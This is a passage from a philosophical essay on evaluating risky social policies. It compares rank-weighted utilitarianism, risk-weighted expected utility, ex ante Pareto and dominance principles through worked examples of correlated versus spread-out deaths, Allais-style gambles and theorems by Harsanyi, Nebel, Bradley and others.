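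All that remains is to turn weights on possibilities into weights on people. Behind the veil, an 80% chance of having at least utility 4 just is the fact that 80% of people will have at least utility 4. If a benefit with an 80% chance has a weight of r(0.8) for the chooser, a benefit that only the best-off 80% enjoy has the same weight in the value of the distribution. So let qₖ be the share of people who do at least as well as welfare level uₖ, and arrange the levels from worst to best. The rank-weighted welfare of an outcome is

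W = u₁ + I(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + I(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here I is the importance function, which Buchak identifies with the most risk-avoidant reasonable risk function. With I(x) = x, the formula gives average utilitarianism. With I(x) = 0 for every share below 1, it gives maximin. A convex function such as I(x) = x² gives a rule between the two, in which the worst-off tenth of the population has a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the best-off tenth has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. If nobody's rank changes, taking one unit of welfare from each person in the worst-off tenth is then justified only if each person in the best-off tenth gains at least 19.

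Buchak gives two reasons why an imagined preference should settle what a real society ought to do. First, the conditions behind the veil exclude what would distort our moral judgement, which includes our actual taste for risk as well as knowledge of who we are. Second, the reasons for caution on a stranger's behalf also apply to justice between people. In both cases, we owe a stronger justification for a loss that falls where things are already bad. Buchak gives more weight to the worse off because, in her view, they have stronger claims. This does not imply that inequality is bad in itself, and she does not say that it is.

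Buchak's view fits a finding that is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's. In a study of health care by Eric Nord, subjects gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, but most were much less cautious about their own health. We should expect this gap if the importance function comes from the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude, because most people are less risk-avoidant than that. Buchak also uses the gap to answer Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a society as though it were one person. On her view, a person may choose to take more risk than the default, but society may not shift welfare from some people to others in the same way.

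The argument depends heavily on the default risk attitude. According to Buchak, if the people behind the veil had the typical risk attitude of an actual population, they would put extra weight on both the very worst off and the very best off. The argument also depends on r being part of rational preference. The economist John Quiggin had already applied a similar rule behind the veil, but he interpreted its weights as optimism or pessimism about the odds and saw no reason to use them in social choice. He was surely right about weights of that kind, so the argument can persuade only someone who accepts Buchak's account of rational risk-taking.

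Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, attacks the assumption about equal chances. He considers Rawls's own question of how the basic institutions of a society should distribute rights, opportunities and income. To calculate REU, the people behind the veil would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under every principle they might adopt. Weithman doubts that anyone could have this information, and he argues that the moral ideals behind the choice of such fundamental principles would forbid using it anyway. This may well be a good reason not to use Buchak's rule to choose the basic structure of society, but it is a weaker reason not to use the rule in our town, where the numbers are given.

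### Six rules for the town

Buchak's argument covers only distributions that are certain, so anyone applying her conclusion to a possible catastrophe has to decide at what stage to account for the risk. Let Aₛ be average welfare and Wₛ rank-weighted welfare in outcome s. The simplest rule takes the expected value of Aₛ. This is Harsanyi's rule with equal weights, and the argument for it is his theorem.

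The town's cautious officials instead take the REU of Aₛ, by analogy with a person who gives extra weight to the worst that could happen to her. Nebel considers this combination of utilitarianism and REU when discussing the two people with the coin.

Someone concerned about the worse off will replace Aₛ with Wₛ. She might then take its expected value, reasoning that a society needs no extra caution once it has given extra weight to the worse off. Or she might take its REU, which gives extra weight to worse-off people within each outcome and also to worse outcomes. Nebel regards this second approach as perhaps the most obvious way to extend rank-weighted utilitarianism to risky choices, since REU is supposed to be the correct theory of choice under risk.

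All of these rules are ex post except Harsanyi's, which we can read either way. A person who thinks only individuals' prospects matter will calculate each person's REU first and then average the results. She defers to people's caution about their own lives and adds none on the town's behalf. Nebel defines a variant that gives more weight to people whose REU is lower. It makes no difference in the town, where everyone has the same prospect. If a technology threatened only people with a certain genetic condition, the variant would count the danger more heavily than a simple average would.

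Finally, we could put the whole choice behind the veil. The chooser then knows neither who she is nor what will happen, so she faces a single lottery with a chance of pₛ/n of being person i in outcome s, and she evaluates it by its REU. Nebel argues that Buchak's reasoning actually leads to this rule, and objects to the reasoning because the rule can recommend what is worse for everyone.

Neither Buchak nor Nebel discusses this case, so the values below are an original calculation, with x² as both the risk function and the importance function.

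| Rule | Formula | Common-fate option | Spread-out option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total per head | Σₛ pₛAₛ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| REU of the total per head | REU of Aₛ | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Expected rank-weighted welfare | Σₛ pₛWₛ | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| REU of rank-weighted welfare | REU of Wₛ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of each person's REU | (1/n) Σᵢ REU of person i's prospect | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| REU behind the veil | REU of the lottery with chances pₛ/n | 0.81 | 0.81 |

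We can check the table by calculating both measures of welfare in each case. Average welfare and rank-weighted welfare are both 1 if everyone lives and both 0 if everyone dies. Under the lottery, average welfare is certain to be 0.9, and rank-weighted welfare is certain to be 0.9² = 0.81, because only the best-off 90% gain the increase from 0 to 1.

### Bad totals and badly-off people

Only two of the rules distinguish between the options, and they do so in opposite directions. Extra weight on bad totals favours spreading the deaths out, because it lowers the value of a gamble on the total, and the lottery involves no such gamble. Extra weight on the worse off favours a common fate, because it lowers the value of an outcome in which some people do much worse than others. (It doesn't make the death of the whole town any less bad, as that outcome still has the lowest possible value.)

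Rank-weighting gives each additional death less weight than the one before, so it is not a kind of catastrophe aversion. When d of the 1,000 residents die, the town's rank-weighted welfare is (1 − d/1,000)². The first death lowers it by 0.001999 and the last by 0.000001, so the first counts 1,999 times as much. If we instead measure badness by the square of the death toll, the last death counts 1,999 times as much as the first. Someone who maximizes expected rank-weighted welfare would side with the majority in most of the surveys and choose the gamble with lives. Her reason would be respectable, since she thinks people who die while their neighbours live have an especially strong claim to help.

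When we combine the two kinds of extra weight by taking the REU of rank-weighted welfare, they cancel exactly, but only because we used x² for both. In general, the common-fate option is worth r(0.9) and the lottery is worth I(0.9). If society used r(x) = x³ for outcomes and I(x) = x² for people, the values would be 0.729 and 0.81, so it would choose the lottery. If we swap the functions, the common-fate option is worth more by the same margin.

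Buchak, however, holds that the importance function is the most risk-avoidant reasonable risk function, so no reasonable r can put r(0.9) below I(0.9). A society that is as concerned about the worse off as she recommends, and reasonably cautious about outcomes, will therefore never prefer the lottery in our town, though it may be indifferent.

### When the disaster kills a minority

The cancellation in the town depends on the disaster killing everybody, which most imaginable disasters would not do. The next table compares the new technology that might kill 1% of humanity with the older one it would replace. It uses the same measure of welfare as in the town and treats the older technology's toll as certain. The table, also an original calculation with x² throughout, shows how far each option falls short of a value of 1, in hundred-thousandths.

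| Rule | Release the new technology | Keep the older technology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per head | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| REU of the total per head | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected rank-weighted welfare | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| REU of rank-weighted welfare | 3.98 | 2.00 |
| Average of each person's REU | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| REU behind the veil | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Rank-weighting now gives the release almost no advantage over the older technology. Even in the disaster, 99% of people live, so the 80 million victims are a small group at the bottom of an unequal distribution, as are the 80,000 victims of the older technology. The extra weight on the worse off therefore roughly doubles the badness of both options. Caution about outcomes then doubles the badness of the release again but doesn't change the badness of the older technology.

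If a disaster has a small chance of happening and would kill a share f of the population, the release is about 2 − f times as bad, under the REU of rank-weighted welfare, as a spread-out option with the same expected deaths. The ratio is close to 2 when the disaster kills 1% of people, 1.5 when it kills half, and 1 when it kills everyone. Oddly, someone who combines the two kinds of weight is most averse to correlated deaths when the victims are a small minority, and not averse to them at all when nobody survives. The combination is therefore unlikely to support someone whose main worry is human extinction.

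### Risk-averse planners without rank-weighting

REU is only one way for a society to be cautious. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, asks which planners satisfy general conditions on how to value a risky policy that affects several groups. The policy's value may depend only on the possible payoffs and their probabilities. A clear improvement in the payoffs must never make a policy worse. Adding the same unrelated risk to two policies must not change how the planner ranks them.

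Every such planner turns out to work with one or more versions of the following procedure. Choose welfare weights q for the groups and add up their payoffs with those weights, which gives a single uncertain number Z. Then replace Z with the certain amount

Kₐ(Z) = (1/a) log E[e^(aZ)],

where E stands for the expected value and a negative a represents aversion to risk. The planner may average the results over many choices of q and a. When nothing is uncertain, the formula just returns the weighted sum, so none of these planners is a rank-weighted utilitarian.

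The order in which we combine persons and outcomes still matters. Two planners for the town might both set a at −1 and rank certain outcomes by average welfare. If one averages over the residents first and then adjusts for risk, she values the common-fate option in the 9% version at about 0.856 and the lottery at 0.9. If the other adjusts each resident's prospect for risk first and then averages, he also values the common-fate option at about 0.856, but the lottery at only 0.841. Whitmeyer gives a similar example with two groups, in which one planner is indifferent between a gamble and a certain outcome and another, with the same average welfare weights, prefers the certain outcome. So we can't infer whether a society is averse to catastrophe even from its complete ranking of riskless policies.

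In the original pair, where both options give each resident a 10% risk, no risk-averse planner of this type prefers the common-fate option. Under that option, the weighted total is either 0 or 1 whatever the welfare weights, which is as variable as a total with a mean of 0.9 can be. A planner who looks at one resident at a time is indifferent, and any other risk-averse planner prefers the lottery.

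Planners who are Pareto-monotone in Whitmeyer's sense need not satisfy ex ante Pareto. His condition requires a planner to rank one policy at least as high as another if we can match up their possible outcomes, with equal probabilities, so that every group does at least as well under the first policy in each match. This compares outcomes state by state, whereas ex ante Pareto compares each person's prospects separately. In the 9% version no such matching exists, because the common-fate option might kill everybody and the lottery always leaves 900 people alive. The planner who averages first therefore meets Whitmeyer's condition and still chooses the lottery, which gives every resident a worse prospect.

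## Testing the rules against ex ante Pareto

In the 9% version of the town's choice, the lottery raises each resident's risk of death by one percentage point. The cautious officials would accept a larger increase. Suppose the common-fate option again carries its original 10% risk, but the lottery will now kill 180 people. The officials, who apply r(x) = x² to average welfare, still value the common-fate option at 0.81. They value the lottery at 0.82, because it is certain that 82% of the town will live. So they hold the lottery, and each resident faces an 18% risk of death instead of 10%.

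As in the 9% version, no resident will agree with them, whatever her own attitude to risk. A more risk-averse resident will object more strongly. The gap between r(0.9) and r(0.82), her values for the two options, is 0.08 if she maximizes expected utility and about 0.14 if r(x) = x².

### The price of avoiding a common fate

Suppose more generally that a common-fate option has a probability p of a disaster that kills a share f of the population. Average welfare is 1 if there is no disaster and 1 − f if there is, so the REU of the average is

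(1 − f) + r(1 − p)f = 1 − f[1 − r(1 − p)].

A spread-out option that is certain to kill a share s is worth 1 − s. The officials are therefore indifferent when s = f[1 − r(1 − p)]. The expected share of deaths under the common-fate option is fp, and if we divide s by this we get the number of certain deaths the officials will accept to avoid one expected death from the disaster:

price = [1 − r(1 − p)] / p.

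The share f has dropped out, so the number of deaths the officials will accept to avoid one expected death is the same whether the disaster would kill 1% of people or all of them. With r(x) = x², that number is 2 − p. In the town it is 1.9, so the officials will accept up to 190 deaths. For the new technology, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 80 million people, it is 1.999. The officials would keep the older technology to avoid an expected 80,000 deaths, even if the older technology killed almost 160,000 people. Everyone's risk of death would then be nearly twice what it had to be.

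On a graph of r, the price is the slope of the straight line between the points at 1 − p and 1. If r is convex, this line gets steeper as p shrinks, and its slope approaches the slope of r at 1. For a risk-avoidant society, the price is therefore always above 1 and is highest for the least likely disasters.

It is hard to say what the slope at 1 should be. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. Her suggestion fixes r(0.5) at 1/6 but leaves much open, as the second and third rows of the next table show with two functions that both give the halves these weights. The figures are original calculations, and the last column gives the number of scattered deaths that officials would accept rather than release the new technology.

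| How officials weigh bad totals | Price in the town (p = 10%) | Price for the new technology (p = 0.1%) | Scattered deaths accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) = x² | 1.90 | 2.00 | 160,000 |
| r(x) = x^2.585 | 2.38 | 2.58 | 207,000 |
| r(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^0.263 | 5.46 | 163 | 13 million |
| Expected square of the death toll | 3.16 | 31.6 | 2.5 million |

Buchak could reasonably reply that the third function is too cautious, since it puts more than half of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes. But she would need a further principle to exclude it. Intuitions about gambles with even odds do not settle how many deaths a society may accept to avoid a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

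Officials who minimize the expected square of the death toll are indifferent between s certain deaths and a probability p of f deaths when s² = pf². They would therefore accept up to 1/√p certain deaths to avoid each expected death, a ratio that grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 1,000.

### The reverse failure

A society that cares about the worse off rather than about bad totals makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the lottery again kills 100 people, but the chance that everyone dies under the common-fate option rises to 18%. With I(x) = x², expected rank-weighted welfare is still 0.81 for the lottery but 0.82 for the common-fate option. Officials who use this rule will therefore choose the common-fate option, and again each resident faces an 18% risk of death when she could have faced a 10% risk. The formula for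 the extra risk is the same, with I in place of r and the share of certain deaths in place of p.

How badly this rule fails depends on how many people the disaster would kill. If it would kill 1% of humanity, the officials will tolerate a probability of only 1.005 in 1,000, hardly worse for anyone than the 1 in 1,000 that would match the older technology's risk. If it would kill everyone, they will tolerate an almost 2 in 100,000 chance of human extinction to eliminate accidents that give each person a risk of 1 in 100,000.

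Taking the REU of rank-weighted welfare doesn't always avoid both mistakes. The two kinds of extra weight cancelled in the town, but they don't cancel when the disaster kills a minority. In that case, officials who use this rule would accept about 159,000 scattered deaths to avoid the release. Nebel shows that the rule can also fail when nobody's life is at stake. He describes several prospects for two people, Cat and Dan, with two equally likely states of the world, and uses weights that match r(x) = I(x) = x². Four of these prospects are useful here.

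| | Welfare in state 1 (Cat, Dan) | Welfare in state 2 (Cat, Dan) | Rank-weighted welfare in states 1 and 2 | REU (Cat, Dan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 |
| Prospect 2 | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 |
| Prospect 3 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 |
| Prospect 4 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 |

Prospect 2 stochastically dominates prospect 1 for both Cat and Dan, so each of them prefers it whatever their attitude to risk. But rank-weighted welfare is certain to be 32 under prospect 1 and could be as low as 29 under prospect 2. Its REU is therefore 32 for prospect 1 and (3/4)(29) + (1/4)(39) = 31.5 for prospect 2, so a society that uses this rule chooses prospect 1, which is worse for both people. If it maximized the expected value of rank-weighted welfare instead, it would choose prospect 2, by 34 to 32.

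### The Allais paradox with two people

If the town's officials stopped being cautious about the total, they would agree with the residents. Whether this works in general depends on how cautious people are about their own prospects. In the town, each resident either lives or dies, so everyone who values survival ranks the options by her chance of living, however cautious she is. With three or more welfare levels, a cautious person and an expected utility maximizer can rank prospects differently, and then even a risk-neutral society can go against what everyone wants.

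Mogensen's example of this is based on the Allais paradox. One of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn at random, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

These are the gambles in Allais's two choices, where most people prefer B to A and C to D. According to *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022), a reason they often give is that choosing A over B means giving up a certain fortune, whereas choosing C over D doesn't.

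The preferences are puzzling because the two choices differ only in what happens on tickets 1–89. On those tickets A and B both pay $1 million, and C and D both pay nothing. On the other eleven tickets A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The sure-thing principle, which is central to expected utility theory, requires us to ignore any outcome that two options share. If we do, we must prefer A to B whenever we prefer C to D.

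To see how REU theory fits these preferences, let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5, and let r(x) = x². Then

- A is worth r(0.99)(1) + r(0.1)(0.5) = 0.9801 + 0.005 = 0.9851, and B is worth 1;
- C is worth r(0.1)(1.5) = 0.015, and D is worth r(0.11)(1) = 0.0121.

Moving from A to B and moving from C to D each remove a 1% chance of getting nothing. That chance has a weight of nearly 2% in A, where every other outcome is good, but hardly any weight in C, where the person will probably end up with nothing anyway.

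Suppose that two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have this risk function and these utilities, and that utility measures welfare. A planner has to choose one of two gambles for them. Gamble E gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok. Gamble F gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea 0.9851, Beom-seok 0.0121 |
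| Gamble F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0.015 |

Both of them prefer F, so ex ante Pareto favours F. But on every ticket, the two gambles give the same welfare levels and differ only in who gets which level. On tickets 1–89 and ticket 100, one person has 1 and the other has 0. On tickets 90–99, one has 1.5 and the other has 1. If outcomes satisfy anonymity, F's outcome is exactly as good as E's on every ticket, so it is hard to see how F could be the better gamble.

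That last step relies on state-by-state dominance. In its usual form, this principle requires choosing one option over another if the first has a better outcome in every state of the world. The step also uses an extension, on which neither of two options is better if their outcomes are equally good in every state. Any rule that satisfies anonymity and the extended principle ranks E and F equally, including Harsanyi's risk-neutral rule, which gives both gambles an expected total of 1.15.

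The conflict remains even when the outcomes of E and F are not tied. If we take 0.001 units of welfare from each person on every ticket under F, Afryea values F at 0.999 and Beom-seok values it at 0.014. Both still have better prospects under F than under E, but F's outcome is now certain to be worse than E's on any view that satisfies anonymity and counts more welfare for everyone as an improvement.

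### Following each person's own valuation

A planner who ranks options by the average of each person's REU will choose F. She never violates ex ante Pareto, because an option with a higher REU for everyone also has a higher average. But she does violate state-by-state dominance, and Mogensen, in an earlier version of his paper, gives a case in which she does so by a wide margin. Afryea and Beom-seok can each have welfare 5 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. With r(x) = x², the toss is worth (0.25)(11) = 2.75 to each of them. Their REUs sum to 5.5 for the toss and 10 for the status quo, so the planner keeps the status quo, even though the toss would raise total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin landed.

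Someone who cares about the worse off won't find this example very troubling, since she thinks 5 each is a better outcome than 11 and 0. She can't give the same reply about E and F, because their outcomes are equally unequal on every ticket. Mogensen concludes that a planner who strictly prefers F must care about something besides the value of outcomes, and so can't be a consequentialist. (He has a further reason for preferring F, to do with which risks we may impose on other people.)

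The variant that gives more weight to people with lower REUs has trouble even with outcomes that a rank-weighted utilitarian can rank. Under prospect 2 in Nebel's table, Cat's REU is 39 and Dan's is 29, which gives a weighted average of 31.5. Under prospect 3, both have an REU of 32, so this rule favours prospect 3. But if we choose it and then learn that state 2 has come about, we will wish we had chosen prospect 2, which would have given Cat more and Dan the same. We will also wish this if we learn that state 1 has come about, since welfare levels of 32 and 28 are better than 24 and 32 if it doesn't matter who has which.

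Nebel illustrates the result by supposing that we can learn which state we are in by turning over a napkin. If we are rank-weighted utilitarians, we know that we will choose prospect 2 if we look, whatever the napkin shows. The rule ranks that plan below choosing prospect 3 without looking, so we ought not to look, even if each of us would get some very small benefit from looking. Nebel does not consider this objection decisive, and neither should we, but it is serious, because a planner who defers to people's caution about their own lives may have to refuse free information that would improve the outcome for certain.

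### Choosing from behind the veil

The veil rule seems to avoid this choice, because it doesn't deal with either persons or outcomes first. When all the town's residents have the same prospect, it ranks the options exactly as each of them does, so officials who use it will never accept 180 deaths to avoid a 10% risk to everyone. But this agreement can disappear when people's prospects differ.

Suppose there are two options. In the first, person 1 has welfare 1 for certain and person 2 has 2.02. In the second, person 1 has a 90% chance of 1.2 and a 10% chance of 0, and person 2 has 2 for certain.

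| | Person 1 | Person 2 | REU of person 1 | REU behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 for certain | 2.02 for certain | 1 | 1.255 |
| Second option | 1.2 with a chance of 90%, otherwise 0 | 2 for certain | 0.972 | 1.283 |

With r(x) = x², both people prefer the first option. Behind the veil, the first option is an even chance of 1 or 2.02, which is worth 1 + (0.25)(1.02) = 1.255. The second option is a 5% chance of 0, a 45% chance of 1.2 and a 50% chance of 2, which is worth (0.9025)(1.2) + (0.25)(0.8) = 1.283. So the person behind the veil chooses the second option, although she knows it is worse for whichever person she turns out to be.

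Person 1's gamble shows why. She risks losing 1 to gain 0.2, so she should take the gamble only if the gain has at least five times the weight of the loss. In her own assessment, the weights are 0.81 and 0.19, a ratio of about 4.3, so she refuses. Behind the veil, the chance of ending up with nothing is only half as large, and the chance of being the better-off person is mixed in with it. The weights become 0.6525 and 0.0975, a ratio of about 6.7, so the gamble looks attractive. This is the Allais paradox again, with the other person in the role of tickets 1–89.

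Nebel's example uses prospects 3 and 4 in his table. Cat and Dan both value prospect 3 at 32 and prospect 4 at 31. From behind the veil, prospect 3 is a lottery over 24, 32, 32 and 56, which is worth 30, and prospect 4 is a lottery over 24, 24, 52 and 52, which is worth 31. The veil rule therefore ranks prospect 4 above prospect 3, which violates ex ante Pareto. It also ranks prospect 4 above prospect 1, again by 31 to 30, although rank-weighted welfare is higher under prospect 1 in both states. This violates state-by-state dominance. Both violations arise because the rule treats every combination of a person and a state as an outcome of the same lottery. Someone who uses it can't distinguish a coin toss that gives Cat and Dan equal chances of 52 and 24 from a policy that is certain to give 52 to Cat and 24 to Dan.

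This is especially awkward for Buchak. REU theory requires an individual to respect state-by-state dominance, and she defends the veil on the grounds that our choices must be justifiable to each person. That requirement seems to support ex ante Pareto. Nebel objects to the argument from REU theory to rank-weighted utilitarianism. He doesn't claim to have refuted either view, though he is inclined to reject both for other reasons. I think his objection succeeds, at least when the policies being compared are themselves risky.

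### The general results

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Harsanyi's theorem, which *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018) calls the Social Aggregation Theorem, assumes that society maximizes expected utility. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) credits Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* with showing that we can assume much less. If each person maximizes expected utility, then ex ante Pareto and state-by-state dominance, with some weak further conditions, require society to rank policies by a sum of utilities. Replacing expected utility with REU at the social level only therefore doesn't help. REU respects dominance, so the resulting rule must violate ex ante Pareto somewhere unless it still adds up utilities.

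Nebel proves a related result for rank-weighted utilitarianism. His proof assumes only that a person is indifferent between prospects that give her the same chances of the same outcomes, not that she maximizes anything in particular. Suppose a fair coin determines the welfare of four people. Under one policy, they get 32, 32, 32 and 32 if it lands heads, and 16, 64, 80 and 80 if it lands tails. Under the other, they get 16, 64, 32 and 32 on heads, and 32, 32, 80 and 80 on tails. Each person has the same prospect under both policies, so everyone is indifferent. But rank-weighted welfare is 32 or 47 under the first policy and 27 or 44 under the second, so the first policy is better however the coin lands. Every rank-weighted rule produces some conflict of this kind, because whether a gain of 32 for one person justifies a loss of 16 for another depends on how well off the two unaffected people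 are. Such conflicts also arise for any other theory on which the welfare of unaffected people can change which option is better, including standard versions of egalitarianism.

Nebel's second result generalizes the case of Afryea and Beom-seok. If people's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, then ex ante Pareto, anonymity and the extended form of state-by-state dominance are inconsistent. This applies to both Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory and REU theory. His third result is that the veil rule violates both ex ante Pareto and state-by-state dominance, even in their weaker original forms, whenever it departs from expected utility.

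Those two people had the same attitude to risk. Simon Blessenohl had already found a similar conflict for people whose attitudes differ, in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020). As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) puts his dilemma, it seems that we must sometimes choose either what everyone disprefers or what is sure to turn out worse than something else. In a simple example, Afryea keeps the risk function x², and Beom-seok maximizes expected utility. One of them will get 5 for certain, and the other will toss a coin for 11 or nothing. Both want Beom-seok to toss, because the toss is worth 2.75 to her and 5.5 to him. But for each result of the coin, the welfare levels are the same whoever tosses it. If each of them gets 0.1 less in every outcome when Beom-seok tosses, both will still want him to, although this is now certain to turn out worse than having Afryea toss.

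It would be natural to blame ex ante Pareto for asking too much. Bradley therefore replaces it with a much weaker condition. He assumes that the rankings are complete, transitive and continuous, that they respond positively to welfare, and that they cover every possible distribution of welfare. His three substantive premises are then as follows:

- Outcome Anonymity: this is simply anonymity under a longer name.
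- State Dominance: if one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the first prospect is at least as good overall.
- Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. But this applies only when, in every state, the two prospects' outcomes are reshufflings of each other, or when everyone is equally well off in every state under both.

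These premises are weak enough for many egalitarians to accept, but they have three strong consequences. A given prospect must be equally good for anyone who has it, however sensitive they are to risk. Neither individual nor social betterness can depend on whether the probabilities are known. And both must satisfy the sure-thing principle.

The second consequence matters because we seldom know the probability that a new technology will cause a disaster. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn has five black and five white balls, and another has ten balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Bradley imagines two people betting on the same draw, one on black and the other on white. Exactly one of them will win, whichever urn they use. If it were better for each of them to bet on the first urn, ex ante Pareto would require a planner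 to prefer that urn, but anonymity and dominance would require her to be indifferent.

Bradley's theorem counts against officials who apply a risk function to the town's average welfare, because they violate the sure-thing principle, but it allows some kinds of catastrophe aversion. Officials who minimize the expected square of the death toll satisfy all three of his premises if what is good for each resident reflects the same diminishing value of welfare. In the 9% version they still hold the lottery. His Pareto condition does not forbid this, because the lottery always leaves some people dead and others alive, whereas the common-fate option never does. Criticizing these officials requires the full ex ante Pareto principle, which they can reject while accepting everything Bradley assumes.

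Other theorems derive expected utility theory rather than assume it. Cibinel attributes such results to an earlier paper by Mongin and Pivato and to David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas.

### Which premise to give up

Expected utility theorists take these results as support for their view. They either deny that people may reasonably have the Allais preferences or describe the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than simply ending up with nothing, and if we count that difference as part of a person's welfare, the Allais preferences can fit the theory. Afryea and Beom-seok's outcomes on ticket 100 would then no longer be reshufflings of each other, so the paradox would disappear.

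The utility function whose expected value people maximize must also measure their welfare. Two people can both maximize expected utility and still differ in how cautious they are about welfare, which is all we need for the case with the coin. Cibinel doubts that we can remove this difference by defining welfare in terms of risky choices. Suppose we care only about how well off somebody is, and we know that he is in pain. We should hope that he is in less pain, whatever his attitude to risk. If that attitude helped to determine his welfare, we might have to be indifferent between more pain for a risk-seeking person and less pain for a cautious one. This seems a good reason to keep welfare separate from attitudes to risk, though Cibinel admits that it is not a conclusive refutation.

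Planners who rank options by each person's REU give up state-by-state dominance. They can defend this with an old argument of Diamond's. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. Yet anonymity and dominance imply that the two procedures are equally good, since either way one person gets the benefit and the other doesn't. Bradley points out, however, that the main rivals of expected utility theory all rely on dominance themselves. A defender of REU who rejects dominance for society has to explain why it should hold for a person but not for a group. Another possible reply is to count unfair treatment as a harm to the person who never had a chance. But if welfare includes every harm of that sort, it presumably also includes the harms of facing a risk, which leaves less reason to depart from expected utility.

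Cibinel's solution is to give up welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters to how good an outcome is. Suppose two people can have a welfare level of 5 each, or a coin toss can give one of them 10 and the other 0. If they both like taking risks, ex ante Pareto favours the toss. By dominance, at least one of the toss's outcomes must be better than 5 each, and because its two outcomes are equally good, both must be. If the two people both dislike risk, the same reasoning implies that 5 each is better than 10 and 0. The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so something else must affect which outcome is better. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* develops one version of this idea, in which people's complaints against a choice depend on their attitudes to risk.

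Rejecting welfarism also creates problems. Cibinel proves that every theory of this kind either fails to respect the value of welfare in some important way or gives some people's welfare priority over others' because of their attitudes to risk, even when no risk is involved. It would be strange, for example, to let patients' attitudes to risk decide who gets the last dose of a medicine that is certain to work.

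The remaining premises are harder to give up here. A parent may reject anonymity to favour her own children, but public officials have no such excuse. We could also allow some pairs of prospects to be incomparable, which Bradley thinks may be the right response when we lack evidence about the probabilities. But that would not affect the town's choice, because the probabilities there are known.

This leaves ex ante Pareto. Even if every view has to reject some principle, that does not justify the town's officials in rejecting this one, because the principles do not conflict in the town's case. With only two welfare levels at stake, Harsanyi's rule satisfies anonymity, state-by-state dominance and ex ante Pareto, whatever the residents' attitudes to risk. No theorem forces the officials to accept 180 deaths to avoid a 10% risk to everyone. If they do so, they need an independent reason to think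 that a preference shared by all the residents does not bind them.

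## Whether a unanimous preference must be followed

The officials could look for such a reason in the agreement itself. When people agree by accident, or only because none of them knows enough, a planner may have good grounds for ignoring what they all want. Those grounds would help the town's officials only if they applied to residents who would rather face a 9% chance that everyone dies than a lottery that kills 100 of them. They would also have to count in favour of the lottery, since grounds that only weakened the residents' preference would give the officials no reason to go against it.

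### Agreement for opposite reasons

Imagine a poor country separated by a river from a rich and fast-growing neighbour. An international organization will pay for a bridge if the people want one. Some are tired of the old way of life and think the bridge will end it. The rest love it and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. So everyone wants the bridge. Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and denies that it gives the organization a case for building.

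He argues that officials need a reason to follow a shared preference, and that the fact that people prefer something isn't itself a reason. Officials have to adopt people's reasons for their preferences. They can't do that in the bridge case, because the two groups contradict each other about what will happen and about what would be good.

Another example, from *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, is a war that both sides agree to fight because both are confident. Let victory be worth 1 to each side, defeat 0 and peace 0.8, and suppose each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. Both value the war at 0.9, so both prefer it to peace. But the first side wants to fight only if its chance of winning is above 80%, and the second only if the first side's chance is below 20%. No probability that they could share would make them both want the war. (The numbers are close to those of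 an abstract example by Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*.)

Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of subjective probability, if two people have even slightly different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many pairs of options. People rarely assign the same probabilities to a new technology's effects, so an official who reports that everybody wants the technology should find out why they want it.

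None of this helps the town's officials, because the residents all accept the 9% figure and know that the lottery is fair. Brandl describes a restricted Pareto condition, due to Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, that applies only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to each option's possible outcomes. The condition does not apply to the war, but it applies fully to the town. Harsanyi's theorem holds wherever the condition applies, so the officials must still value outcomes by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities.

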